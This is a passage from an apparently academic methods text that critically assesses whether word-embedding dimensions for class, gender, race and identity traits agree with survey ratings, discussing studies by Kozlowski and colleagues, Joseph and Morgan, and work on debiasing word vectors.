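| Google Ngrams | 0.53 (0.31 to 0.69) | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.85) | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.49) |
| Google News | 0.58 (0.38 to 0.73) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.84) |
| Common Crawl | 0.57 (0.37 to 0.72) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.94) | 0.44 (0.21 to 0.63) |

The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation $r$ from $n$ words into a quantity $z$ with a roughly normal distribution:

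$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad z\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For race in Google Ngrams, $n$ is 58 because "Shanice" was too rare in the books to get a vector. With $r=0.27$, $z$ is 0.277 and its limits are 0.013 and 0.541, which correspond to correlations of 0.01 and 0.49. The data are thus compatible with anything from almost no relationship to one nearly as strong as the typical result for class.

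The intervals also show that the three class results are practically the same, while the gap between Google News and Google Ngrams on race is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of words. The two sets differ in both text and training method, so either or both could have caused the gap.

The Google News scores account for 77 per cent of the variation in gender ratings, 56 per cent in race ratings and 34 per cent in class ratings. The Google Ngrams scores account for 58, 7 and 28 per cent respectively. Predicting class ratings from the Google News scores with the best-fitting line gives a typical error of about 15 points on the 100-point scale. This is only a little better than giving every word the average class rating, which gives a typical error of about 19 points. For gender, the Google News scores cut the typical error from 24 points to 11.

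Gender's advantage may come partly from the word list. The eight first names account for a third of the variation in gender ratings but only a twentieth of the variation in class ratings. Names are an easy test for a gender dimension because writers refer to Molly as "she" and Jake as "he", and pronouns are among the seed words. The list has no comparable group of easy words for class.

Kozlowski and colleagues also used the survey to make one choice in building the Google Ngrams model. They first tried training on four-word as well as five-word strings, found that the resulting model agreed less well with the survey, and kept only the five-word strings. This single choice probably raised the model's correlations with the survey very little, but a researcher who tried dozens of settings and reported the best one would need a second set of ratings to get an unbiased estimate of the agreement.

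### Why the race scores did badly

Kozlowski and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the 0.27. One is that the book collection includes many technical reports and scientific works, which have little of the storytelling in which racial associations would appear. News and web pages may contain more of these associations.

Another is that they converted the books to lower case, to make rare words more frequent. Two of the seven pairs of seed words, "Black"–"White" and "Blacks"–"Whites", then became identical to "black"–"white" and "blacks"–"whites", leaving only five pairs to average out the quirks of individual words.

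Their main worry is that "black" and "white" are also colours. If books often mention black tuxedos and black limousines, the vectors for "tuxedo" and "limousine" could move towards the "black" end of the race dimension for reasons unrelated to race. Respondents placed tuxedos and limousines on the white side of the race scale, at 38 and 33.

These explanations are plausible, but Kozlowski and colleagues did not test them separately, and the first two don't account well for the web vectors, which reached only 0.44. In a 2018 preprint of the same study, they also tried vectors from Wikipedia, which reached 0.49 on race. Only the Google News vectors did well, and their success needs explaining as much as the books' failure.

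The preprint's other race correlations were 0.70 for Google News, 0.42 for Common Crawl and 0.17 for Google Ngrams. The preprint used six pairs of seed words for race, but lower-casing reduced them to four. All three correlations were higher in the published article, which used an extra pair. This fits the idea that more pairs help, although other details may have changed between versions. Readers may see either set of figures, and one sentence of the published article still gives 0.42 where its table gives 0.44.

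The race results may also swing so widely because a few words account for most of the variation in the survey's mean race ratings. Only nine of the 59 words have a race rating above 51: basketball, boxing, jazz, hip hop, rap, Shanice, Aaliyah, Jamal and Tyrone. Names, music and sports account for 94 per cent of the variation, and the other 35 words, which cover jobs, food, vehicles and clothes, account for 6 per cent. Scoring the nine words as 1 and the other 50 as 0 would give a correlation of 0.87 with the survey, well above the best result from any of the vectors.

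The race correlation therefore depends mostly on whether the vectors place a handful of words correctly. One of the nine was missing from the books, and other names on the list may have been too rare there to get reliable vectors. The intervals for race are also less trustworthy than those for class and gender, because Fisher's method assumes that ratings are roughly normally distributed, and the race ratings include a small cluster far from the rest.

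Kozlowski and colleagues cautiously left race out of their analysis of twentieth-century books. But they had not set a minimum correlation in advance, so they relied on judgement when they kept class, with a correlation of 0.53, and dropped race, with 0.27.

### Results within each topic

A single correlation across seven topics can hide large differences between the topics. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of words within a topic, such as steak and hamburger. They took every pair whose survey means differed significantly and counted how often the Google News vectors ordered the two words as the respondents did, which random guessing would do half the time.

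| Topic | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 96.3% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| Food | 93.8% | 88.2% | 68.8% |
| Music | 88.9% | 72.2% | 100% |
| Occupations | 60.9% | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Vehicles | 94.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |
| Clothing | 90.0% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| First names | 77.3% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| All topics | 75.3% | 84.8% | 69.1% |

These percentages are based on few words. Seven foods make only 21 pairs, and one badly placed food affects six of them. The test also leaves out every pair that respondents rated alike, so it can't show whether the vectors contain differences that people do not perceive.

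Kozlowski and colleagues observe that the vectors match the survey ratings better on topics with stronger associations. On race, for example, respondents gave all the clothes similar ratings (standard deviation 4.68 points), and the vectors ordered barely more than half of the pairs correctly. Ratings of first names varied much more (standard deviation 32.46), and the vectors ordered nearly all the pairs correctly.

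Class ratings of occupations are an exception. Respondents' ratings of the eleven jobs ranged from 23 for plumber to 87 for doctor, a wider spread than in any other topic, yet the vectors ordered only 60.9 per cent of the pairs correctly. This may be partly because many of the seed words for wealth, such as "luxurious", "plush" and "sumptuous", describe goods and places more readily than people. A sociologist who wants to rank jobs by class should not rely on the overall correlation of 0.58.

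In the bottom row, the class figure for all topics together is lower than the figures for six of the seven individual topics, most likely because it includes pairs from different topics, such as a sport and a first name. The vectors seem better at ranking sports against each other than at ranking a sport against a name. A whole topic might sit too far towards one end because of the words used to describe it. For instance, shops and magazines may describe even cheap clothes in the language of luxury.

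Mixing topics can also make a correlation look better than it is. If all the clothes ranked above all the vehicles in both the respondents' ratings and the vectors, the correlation would be high even if the order within each topic were random. Here, differences between the topics' average ratings account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in class and race ratings and 4 per cent in gender ratings, so most of the agreement must come from differences within topics. The mixture probably lowered the class correlation. A researcher doing a new study could more reliably compare items within a topic, such as golf and boxing, than items from different topics, such as golf and the name Jamal.

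### Music as an example

Kozlowski and colleagues illustrate the method with the seven music genres. These are the weighted survey means, rounded:

| Genre | Class (100 = upper class) | Race (100 = African American) |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 85 | 18 |
| Jazz | 62 | 64 |
| Techno | 42 | 32 |
| Bluegrass | 33 | 28 |
| Punk | 28 | 26 |
| Hip hop | 28 | 80 |
| Rap | 24 | 84 |

The Google News vectors give much the same results. Opera scores as upper class and white, while techno, punk and bluegrass score as white but lower class. Jazz scores as African American and upper class, and hip hop and rap score towards the working class. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend scoring words on several dimensions at once because no single scale could separate jazz from both opera and rap in this way.

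Music is the one topic in which the vectors ordered every race pair correctly, so this example makes the method look better than it does on other topics. It still shows what kind of agreement the study found. In the preprint, Kozlowski and colleagues note that music historians trace techno to Black artists in Detroit in the 1980s. Respondents and vectors both put techno on the white side, so the scores match a common association rather than the genre's history.

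The averages also don't show how much respondents disagreed. Individual race ratings of bluegrass had a standard deviation of 26 points, compared with 17 for rap. Some respondents may have confused bluegrass with the blues.

Hip hop and rap have low class ratings and high ratings on the African American scale. Overall, mean class and race ratings correlate at −0.43 across the 59 words in *Geometry of Culture*. A dimension meant to measure race that partly measured poverty would therefore still show some agreement with the race ratings. Kozlowski and colleagues do not report whether the embedding's race scores correlate more strongly with race ratings than its class scores do, so the study is better evidence of convergent validity than of discriminant validity. Anyone can calculate the missing correlations from the public survey means and vectors.

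### How far the results extend

The intervals around the correlations show how much the results might change with another 59 words chosen in the same way, but not with words chosen differently. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for words with strong associations, and most nouns in a dictionary have weaker class associations than "opera" or "limousine". A narrower range of ratings lowers a correlation even if the vectors are just as accurate. If the class ratings of ordinary nouns varied half as widely and the typical error stayed the same, the correlation of 0.58 for Google News would fall to about 0.34.

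Choosing words with marked associations is reasonable for a researcher with a similar purpose, such as finding out whether golf or boxing has more upper-class associations, because the survey used words of this sort. The results offer much less support for scoring all 50,000 common words in a corpus and interpreting small differences between them.

### The ratings from 1958

Kozlowski and colleagues made a second check with a longer list of more ordinary words. *An atlas of semantic profiles for 360 words* (Jenkins, Russell and Suci, 1958) gives average ratings for other psychologists to use in experiments. Thirty college students rated each word on twenty semantic differential scales, such as hard–soft, fast–slow and good–bad.

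Kozlowski and colleagues trained vectors on American books from 1950 to 1959 and built a dimension for each scale from its original pair of opposites and similar pairs. For kind–cruel, they added pairs such as "tender"–"callous" and "merciful"–"merciless". They excluded eleven entries that were phrases, such as "neurotic man", or too rare in the books, such as "briny". This left 349 words, about six times as many as in their own survey.

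All twenty correlations were positive and statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. Six exceeded 0.60, including those for kind–cruel, good–bad, beautiful–ugly and true–false. With 349 words, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.53 to 0.66, much narrower than the intervals for the 59 words. Significance alone means little with this many words, since a correlation of 0.14 would reach it.

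The lower correlations mostly came from scales on which the words' average ratings varied little. On rounded–angular, for example, the students rated most words near the middle. The seed words may also have lowered the correlations, since the pairs for that scale include "dull"–"sharp", which could just as well separate stupid from clever or boring from exciting.

Because the scales overlap, the twenty successes are weaker evidence than twenty independent results would be. The four scales named above each have a good end and a bad end, so vectors that captured only a general difference between good and bad could still do well on all four. When Kozlowski and colleagues analysed the students' ratings, three principal components accounted for the great majority of the variation, much as Osgood's work would predict.

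The vector scores for the same words on the same twenty dimensions were about as concentrated, and so were the scores for the 50,000 most common words in the books. The vectors contain far more information than these scales capture, since the largest component of the full 300 numbers per word accounts for only 3.4 per cent of the variation. Some of that information could distinguish kindness from beauty, but the correlations with the 1958 ratings do not establish that the kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly scores reflect it. Establishing this would require evidence that the kind–cruel score predicts ratings of kindness better than the beautiful–ugly score does.

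The check shows that vectors trained on old books can recover associations that people of the time reported, at least for one decade and for students, who may have resembled book authors more than most Americans did. The twenty scales include feminine–masculine, so gender is the one dimension that Kozlowski and colleagues tested against both sets of ratings. None of the scales measures wealth or class, and the nearest is successful–unsuccessful. Their study of class across the twentieth century therefore assumes that a class dimension that agrees moderately with respondents from 2016 and 2017 works about as well on books from the 1910s, which neither check could test.

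## Checking scores for kinds of people against survey beliefs

Researchers who study stereotypes need scores for people more than for foods or sports. In the 59-item survey, the Google News vectors matched respondents' class order for only 61 per cent of the pairs of occupations, which gave some reason to doubt such scores. In 2020, Joseph and Morgan tested only identity words, on seventeen dimensions instead of three. They cite Garg and colleagues, whose scores correlated with survey ratings at 0.65 for gender but only 0.15 for ethnicity. Joseph and Morgan wanted to know whether such gaps come from how researchers build the scores or from the beliefs they try to measure.

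### The identity words and the questions

The survey ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with workers in the United States. Of the 252 people who completed it, five failed attention checks, which left 247. Each person rated four randomly chosen identity words, and about fifteen people rated each word.

| Cluster | Identity words |
|---|---|
| Medicine | dentist, doctor, nurse, patient, physician, surgeon |
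| Family | father, mother, brother, sister, son, daughter |
| Politics | politician, senator, Democrat, Republican, liberal, conservative |
| Business | boss, executive, banker, consultant, secretary, intern |
| Law | judge, lawyer, police officer, cop, witness, criminal |
| Gender | man, woman, boy, girl, guy, lady |
| Age | toddler, child, kid, minor, teenager, adult |
| Race and ethnicity | American, Arab, Asian, black, Hispanic, white |
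| Insults | bully, goon, idiot, jerk, punk, thug |
| Random | coach, principal, scientist |

Joseph and Morgan analyzed 56 of the 57 words. They left out "police officer" because some sets of vectors have no entry for two-word phrases.

The seventeen dimensions came from seven questions:

| Dimensions | What respondents did |
|---|---|
| Evaluation, potency, activity | Moved a slider between opposites, such as "powerless, little" and "powerful, big" |
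| Age | Moved a slider from "baby" to 100 or older |
| Gender | Moved a slider from "always male" to "always female" |
| White, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Middle Eastern, Black | Guessed what percentage of people with the identity belong to each group |
| Family, politics, justice, medicine, business, education, religion | Rated how far the identity makes them think of each institution, from "not at all" to "immediate response" |

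In pilot tests, people were confused when asked what percentage of white people are white, so Joseph and Morgan did not ask about race for the words "black", "white", "Hispanic", "Asian" and "Arab", or about gender for the six words in the gender cluster. They still asked about the gender of mothers, brothers and other relatives.

On average, respondents guessed that 47.3 per cent of criminals and 42.4 per cent of thugs are Black, the two highest figures for any identity. Each of the five race sliders started at 20 per cent, which may have pulled answers towards that figure.

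With fifteen ratings per word, the survey means are noisy. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, a mean has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{15}$, or about 5 points. In the 59-item survey, all the standard errors were below 2. Joseph and Morgan also chose not to record these respondents' age, race or education, because they assumed that any group of native speakers living in the country could report the country's shared beliefs. As a result, nobody can weight the sample by these traits or test whether answers differed between the groups. The individual answers are public in Joseph and Morgan's *embedding impressions*, so anyone can estimate how reliable the means are for each dimension.

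### Three older surveys and twelve sets of vectors

To see whether their results held for other data, Joseph and Morgan added three older sets of ratings. One came from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had ten crowd workers rate each occupation as stereotypically female, male or neutral. In that study, the ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions between "she" and "he" in the embedding. Joseph and Morgan used 287 of these occupations.

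Another survey covered 654 identity words on evaluation, potency and activity. *Mean Affective Ratings of 932 Identities, 810 Behaviors, and 660 Modifiers* (Robinson, Smith-Lovin and colleagues, 2016) appears to report the same ratings, which 1,368 undergraduates at the University of Georgia gave between 2012 and 2014. For most words in both surveys, the students' mean ratings are close to those of the 247 online workers, which suggests that fifteen raters per word were enough for these three dimensions.

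The last set concerned personality. In *Word Embeddings (Also) Encode Human Personality Stereotypes*, Agarwal, Durupinar and colleagues (2019) asked American crowd workers what they would expect of a person if they knew only the person's job or nationality. The workers rated 98 professions and 135 nationalities on openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, they rated accountants and priests the least open professions, and Canadians and New Zealanders the most agreeable nationalities. Joseph and Morgan used 195 of these words.

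They scored the words with twelve ready-made sets of vectors. Eight were GloVe sets, trained on Twitter, on Wikipedia and news, or on web pages. Two came from FastText, a successor to word2vec, and one was the word2vec set trained on Google News. The twelfth, NumberBatch, combines vectors learned from text with a database of general knowledge. Six of the sets have fewer than 300 numbers per word, and the smallest have 50.

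Joseph and Morgan took seed words from the labels on the survey's scales, from longer lists they made with a thesaurus, and from lists in earlier studies. They combined these with five published formulas and two hybrids. Each list of seed words could produce 84 different scores for the same word on the same dimension.

A semantic dimension needs two ends, which is a problem for race and institutions because a category like "medicine" has no opposite. For formulas that require a pair, Joseph and Morgan measured family against politics and every other institution against family. They measured white against Black and every other racial group against white. The resulting medicine score shows whether "surgeon" is nearer to "medicine" than to "family", whereas the survey measured only how strongly surgeons bring medicine to mind.

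### How to read the average of 0.32

Across all the surveys, dimensions and settings, the average correlation between scores and survey means was 0.32. A correlation of that size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. If both measures were normally distributed, the scores would put about 60 per cent of pairs of words in the same order as the surveys, against 50 per cent for guessing. The abstract's claim that biases in word embeddings "do, on average, closely mirror survey data" therefore seems too strong.

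The average is a poor guide to any particular measure, though. It includes 50-number vectors from Twitter and seed words that turned out to work badly, and a careful researcher studying gender would use neither. It also mixes dimensions where the scores did well with dimensions where they did badly. A sensible gender score should do much better than 0.32, and a typical score for a racial group will do worse.

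The 95 per cent interval around the average, from 0.31 to 0.33, is narrow because the average covers so many combinations. It does not show how much the result would change with a different set of 56 identity words. Anyone planning to use such scores needs the correlation for their own dimension, with settings they would have chosen in advance. Joseph and Morgan mostly report differences between dimensions instead of a correlation for each, but readers can compute the missing figures with their public code.

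The low average may be partly due to scoring people rather than other things. Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020) developed a method called ValNorm for scoring how pleasant words are, and its scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings of words that do not name social groups. But that result comes from one method on one dimension, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.32 greatly exaggerates the difference between scoring people and scoring other things.

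### What matters more than how

Joseph and Morgan ran a regression to separate the effects of the different choices. Each observation was one combination of dimension, vectors, seed words and formula, and the outcome was that combination's correlation with the survey. The coefficient for a dimension shows how much higher or lower the correlation tends to be for that dimension than for politics, the baseline, when the other choices stay the same.

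Agreement between the scores and the survey depended most on the dimension. It was highest for gender and for associations with institutions, especially medicine, politics, family and justice, though lower for education and religion. It was higher for evaluation and potency than for activity. Age and the five racial dimensions had the lowest or nearly the lowest agreement. Among the racial dimensions, agreement was highest for Black and lowest for Latino.

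The choice of vectors could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, but the differences were smaller among sets with 300 numbers per word. Nine of the twelve sets produced the highest correlation for at least one dimension. This may partly reflect chance, because if the sets were about equally good, small random differences would decide which one ranked first.

The choice of seed words also mattered little, with one large exception. When Joseph and Morgan built the gender dimension from the survey's own labels, "male" and "female", the correlation fell by about 0.5 compared with seed words such as "he" and "she". They do not explain the drop, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of zero in the Google News vectors, which suggests that the two words differ in more than gender.

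Only formulas that adjust a word's scores across related dimensions, for example by considering all the racial groups together, gave a slight but consistent gain.

All these comparisons use scores built from seed words. Joseph and Morgan left out methods that learn from survey ratings, because a researcher often has no ratings to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues tried one such method. They started with WEAT's word-level score, which has words such as "imaginative" and "curious" at one end and their opposites at the other. They then used regression to give each word its own weight, so the weighted sum matched the ratings as closely as possible.

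Both versions were tested on 140 descriptions of people that were not used to fit the regression. With GloVe vectors, the learned weights raised the Spearman correlation from 0.36 to 0.52 for openness and from 0.24 to 0.45 for neuroticism, but hardly changed it for agreeableness. With another set of vectors, the simple score did better on four of the five traits, so learning from ratings does not reliably help.

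In *Using Context-Dependent Embedding to Derive Fundamental Sentiments*, Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson (2022) adapted the language model BERT to estimate ratings that would otherwise need a new survey. The ratings were for affect control theory, a mathematical model that predicts people's behaviour and emotions from how a culture rates the people and actions involved.

### Why the spread of ratings matters

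Joseph and Morgan found that a dimension's accuracy depends closely on how much its survey means vary from word to word. Across dimensions, the variance of the survey means correlated at 0.91 with the regression coefficients. The means for gender range from brothers and fathers to mothers, while most identities get similar percentages on a dimension such as Latino. Kozlowski and colleagues had found the same pattern with everyday objects.

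A simple model shows why. Suppose that the score for each word equals the shared belief plus random error, with both in the same units. If the beliefs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across words and the errors have one of $\tau$, the correlation between them is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

If the errors are 10 points, the correlation $r$ is $20/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.89, on a dimension with a spread of 20 points, and $5/\sqrt{125}$, or 0.45, on one with a spread of 5. The correlation makes the scores look much better on the first dimension, although they are equally accurate in points on both.

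Noise in the survey widens the gap. The last column of this table adds a standard error of about 5 points, which is the value for fifteen respondents if their individual answers had a standard deviation of 20.

| Spread of beliefs | Error in scores | $r$ with exact survey means | $r$ with fifteen respondents per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

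The low correlations for race therefore do not prove that word vectors contain less information about race than about gender. Joseph and Morgan acknowledge that a list of strongly racialised identities with few gender associations might produce higher correlations for race than for gender. Their own list favours certain dimensions by design. Six of its words name people in medicine, so any vectors that separate doctors and nurses from bankers and brothers will do well on the medicine dimension, even if they can't tell which of two other identities people associate more with medicine.

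A low correlation can still reflect a real weakness in the scores. If people's beliefs about two identities differ by 5 points and the scores are off by 10, the scores are a poor guide to which identity people consider more Latino. Surveying more people would make the survey means more precise but would not reduce the error in the scores.

The spread also has to be judged against the scale. The age slider went past 100, but the average ages filled little more than half of it. If the slider had ended at 70, the variance of the ages as a share of the scale would have roughly doubled, but their correlation with the word-vector scores would have stayed the same. The correlation $r$ depends on the spread relative to the error. When dimensions use different scales, the raw variance is only a convenient substitute for that ratio.

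### The labelling task

Variance in a survey does not show whether people use a dimension in everyday life. Joseph and Morgan therefore asked another 402 people to match identities. In some questions, people chose which of four identities a mother, for example, was most likely to also have. In others, they chose who was most likely to be seen with a mother. The four options might be "adult", "sister", "son" and "lady", and people could also answer that all were equally likely or unlikely.

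Each person answered 40 questions, for a total of 16,080 answers. Joseph and Morgan dropped the answers that expressed no preference, about 40 per cent of the total. They used the remaining 9,597 to predict people's choices from how far apart two identities were on each of the first survey's seventeen dimensions.

Differences in evaluation strongly affected people's judgments of whether one person could have both identities. They rarely expected someone to be both a kind of person they considered good and a kind they considered bad. When asked who is seen with whom, people tended to pair powerful identities with less powerful ones, so a difference in potency made a pairing more likely. Joseph and Morgan measured a dimension's importance for labelling by the larger of its coefficients on the two kinds of question.

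The word-vector scores did best on dimensions with a wide spread of ratings, which also tended to be more important for labelling. Joseph and Morgan conclude that the scores work best for beliefs that people rely on when they decide what to call someone. This would help a researcher who has no survey, because theory or other evidence might show which dimensions matter socially.

The evidence for that conclusion is weakened because the same identity words determine the spread of ratings, the accuracy of the scores and the apparent importance of a dimension. For example, race could hardly affect choices between a dentist and a banker if people thought of both as mostly white. Joseph and Morgan cite research showing that people categorise one another by race almost automatically, so low importance in this task does not mean that race is unimportant in life.

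Noise may also have contributed to the link between spread and importance. Before the analysis, Joseph and Morgan rescaled every dimension to have the same spread. On a dimension where the true differences were small, rescaling would have magnified the random differences between survey means, and a noisy predictor usually gets a coefficient closer to zero. A second list of words, chosen to vary widely in race and age, would be a stronger test.

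### Accuracy for single beliefs

A correlation covers all the identities on a dimension, but a historian may care only about one or two, such as thugs or nurses. Joseph and Morgan therefore counted how often the scores ranked each identity word correctly against other words. To judge the age score for "boy", for example, they listed the identities that respondents rated younger or older than boys by more than the sum of the two words' standard errors. The accuracy for "boy" on age is the share of these identities that the scores placed on the correct side of "boy".

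| Ratings | Identity words | Dimensions | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and Morgan | 56 | all seventeen | 74.9% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 287 | gender | 82.1% |
| University of Georgia students | 654 | evaluation, potency, activity | 72.0% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 195 | five personality traits | 71.4% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the scores were about halfway between guessing and perfection. These results look much better than the average correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to about 60 per cent. One reason is that close pairs, which are the hardest to rank, do not count. Another is that, for each dimension, Joseph and Morgan used only the combination of vectors, seed words and formula that correlated best with the same survey.

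Choosing the best-performing settings in this way makes the scores look more accurate than they are. Suppose a dimension had no real relationship with the vectors, and the many overlapping settings amounted to ten independent attempts. With 50 words, the best of the ten would still correlate with the survey at about 0.22 on average and rank about 57 per cent of pairs correctly. The inflation is smaller where the true agreement is strong. A researcher could avoid it by choosing the settings on half of the words and testing them on the other half.

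Joseph and Morgan then tried to explain why the scores ranked some words better than others. They considered how far a word's survey mean lay from the median, how much respondents disagreed, how common the word was and how many meanings it had in WordNet, a dictionary database. Together these accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in accuracy in their own data, and between 17 and 34 per cent in the older data. Only distance from the median consistently predicted accuracy in all four sets of ratings.

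The ranking was almost perfect at the extremes, but in the middle some words were ranked well and others badly. The only exception to this pattern was at the far ends of the Georgia ratings, and Joseph and Morgan attribute it to a few outliers on evaluation. Because people usually agree on extreme cases, Joseph and Morgan conclude that the scores capture "our most extreme and agree-upon beliefs about people".

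Much of this pattern would appear even if the scores were equally accurate for every word. Suppose again that each score has a random error of 10 points. A word with a survey mean of 90 would rank above a word at 50 in 99.8 per cent of cases, because the errors would almost never add up to 40 points. A word at 60 would rank above a word at 50 in only 76 per cent. Words in the middle of the scale would be misranked more often than extreme words because more of the other words have survey means close to theirs.

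Joseph and Morgan advise researchers to concentrate on the most extreme results from word vectors. But their evidence starts from extreme beliefs, and a researcher without a survey can see only extreme scores, some of which will be extreme because of error. In the simple model, if beliefs have a spread of 20 points and errors have a spread of 10, the expected belief is 80 per cent as far from the average as the score is, so a score 30 points above the average suggests a belief 24 points above it. If beliefs have a spread of only 5 points, the expected belief is 20 per cent as far away, and the same score suggests a belief only 6 points above the average. The advice is therefore much safer for gender than for a dimension on which people see few differences.

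The scores can be much more accurate for some identities than for others, even on a single dimension. When identities were ranked by the percentage of their members believed to be Black, the scores ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly but did badly on "liberal". Survey respondents gave liberals the fourth-highest percentage, behind criminals, thugs and Democrats, and "liberal" resembles "thug" and "criminal" on the other factors Joseph and Morgan considered. They do not explain why the scores did worse on "liberal".

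The dimension may partly measure badness. If the corpora link Black people with crime and other unpleasant subjects, "thug" and "criminal" could land at the Black end because they are insults or accusations, while "liberal" would not be shifted in this way. Other insults in the survey could test this. Respondents did not consider jerks or punks especially likely to be Black, so a measure of badness would place those words further towards the Black end than respondents did. Joseph and Morgan do not report such a test of discriminant validity for this or any other dimension, although their public data would allow it.

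### Debiased vectors and the choice of words

The choice of words also affects tests of whether engineers have removed a bias from word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues developed a treatment called hard debiasing. It starts from the gender direction $g$, a vector of length 1, and removes the part of every gender-neutral word that lies along it:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

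After this step, "nurse" has a projection of zero on $g$. The treatment then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. It leaves words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "brother", on their own sides of the gender direction. Of the top 150 analogies that the vectors produced for "she" and "he", crowd workers judged 19 per cent to be stereotypes before the treatment and 6 per cent afterwards.

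Joseph and Morgan checked the debiased vectors against beliefs about gender. The correlation was 0.05 for the identity words in Bolukbasi and colleagues' own ratings, but 0.4 and statistically significant for the words in the new survey. They argue that researchers test debiasing almost entirely on occupations and gender, and that testing a different list of words can reveal bias that those tests miss.

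The two figures are weaker evidence of leftover bias than they seem. A correlation near zero on occupations is what the treatment guarantees, since it sets their projections to zero. The new survey's list, on the other hand, includes "mother", "father", "sister", "brother", "daughter" and "son", which the treatment is supposed to leave gendered. Suppose that ratings run from −1 for always male to 1 for always female, and that these six words sit at the ends on both measures. Suppose also that the other 44 words average zero on the survey, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the treatment has reduced all their scores to exactly zero. The correlation would then be

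$$r=\sqrt{\frac{6}{6+44\times0.5^2}}\approx0.59$$

A correlation of 0.4 could therefore arise even if the treatment had worked perfectly on every word it was meant to change. Repeating the calculation without the six family words would show how much of the correlation remains.

The correlation of 0.05 is also uncertain. Joseph and Morgan report a p-value of .84, which fits a sample of about twenty words. With all 287 occupations, the p-value would be about .40. If the calculation used only about twenty words, the 95 per cent interval would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.5, which includes the 0.4 from the other list.

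In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) give better evidence that bias survives debiasing. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". They then took the 500 most male and 500 most female of the remaining words, as measured before debiasing, and had a program sort the debiased vectors into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the original gender associations for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing.

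Debiasing changes a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but leaves most of its relations to other words intact. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also trained a program to recognise words' original gender associations from the debiased vectors of 1,000 words. It was right for 89 per cent of 4,000 other words. Software that ranks job applicants could pick up the same pattern, even though every occupation now has a gender score of zero.

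Word vectors with little gender bias may still carry other associations. Joseph and Morgan note that an earlier study found the least gender bias in NumberBatch, but in their own tests it was the only set of vectors whose scores consistently correlated strongly with beliefs about age. They warn that this could lead to age discrimination in software. The correlation does not by itself show prejudice, since an accurate measure of age should rate toddlers as younger than senators. An auditor looking for age discrimination would need words whose age associations are stereotypes, such as the names of jobs that adults of any age can do.

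## Choosing the seed words and the text

In the study of identity words, replacing "he" and "she" with the survey's own labels, "male" and "female", cut the correlation for gender by about 0.5. A poor choice of seed words can therefore ruin an otherwise good measure. Researchers without survey ratings can't detect this, so they need other grounds for choosing the seeds and the text.

### How many pairs

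Two opposites always differ in more than the intended meaning. "Poor", for example, also means "bad" and "pitiable", so the direction from "poor" to "rich" partly runs from bad to good. Averaging over several pairs reduces such quirks, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that each pair's difference vector has length 1 and consists of a shared direction plus a quirk of its own, unrelated to the quirks of the other pairs. If $\rho$ is the average cosine similarity between the difference vectors, the average of $n$ pairs has this cosine with the shared direction:

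$$\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

This is the square root of the Spearman–Brown formula, with seed pairs in place of survey respondents.

| Average cosine between pairs | 1 pair | 5 pairs | 10 pairs | 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten pairs of seed words, especially if the pairs are fairly parallel. This fits Kozlowski and colleagues' finding that adding pairs led to a small improvement.

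Adding more word pairs does not help if their quirks are related. If most words for wealth are also compliments, a measure built from forty pairs will reflect the difference between praise and blame as much as one built from ten.

### Which pairs work best

In *Forging Better Axes* (2023), Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston studied how to choose better pairs of seed words. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) describe Boutyline and Johnston's survey in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. Its 1,750 respondents were roughly representative of the US population on the main demographic traits. The survey covered 360 words on 40 scales, far more than the 59 words and three scales of the 2019 study. Each respondent saw only part of the list, and an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale, for a total of about 346,000 ratings.

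Boutyline and Johnston compared several measures of a seed list's reliability by how well they explained the accuracy of the resulting dimension. According to the documentation for *test_anchors*, a function for checking seed lists, the best was PairDir, which measures how parallel the seed pairs' difference vectors are. PairDir is high if the vector from "poor" to "rich" points in nearly the same direction as the vector from "poverty" to "affluence". It plays the same role as $\rho$ in the model above.

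A researcher can calculate PairDir from the vectors alone, so it is useful for periods and groups that no survey covers. But it measures only how consistent the word pairs are with each other, and consistent pairs can still misrepresent the concept. Pairs such as "rich"–"poor" and "richest"–"poorest" will be nearly parallel partly because they share the same quirks. Adding more forms of the same two words would raise PairDir without bringing the dimension closer to what people mean by class.

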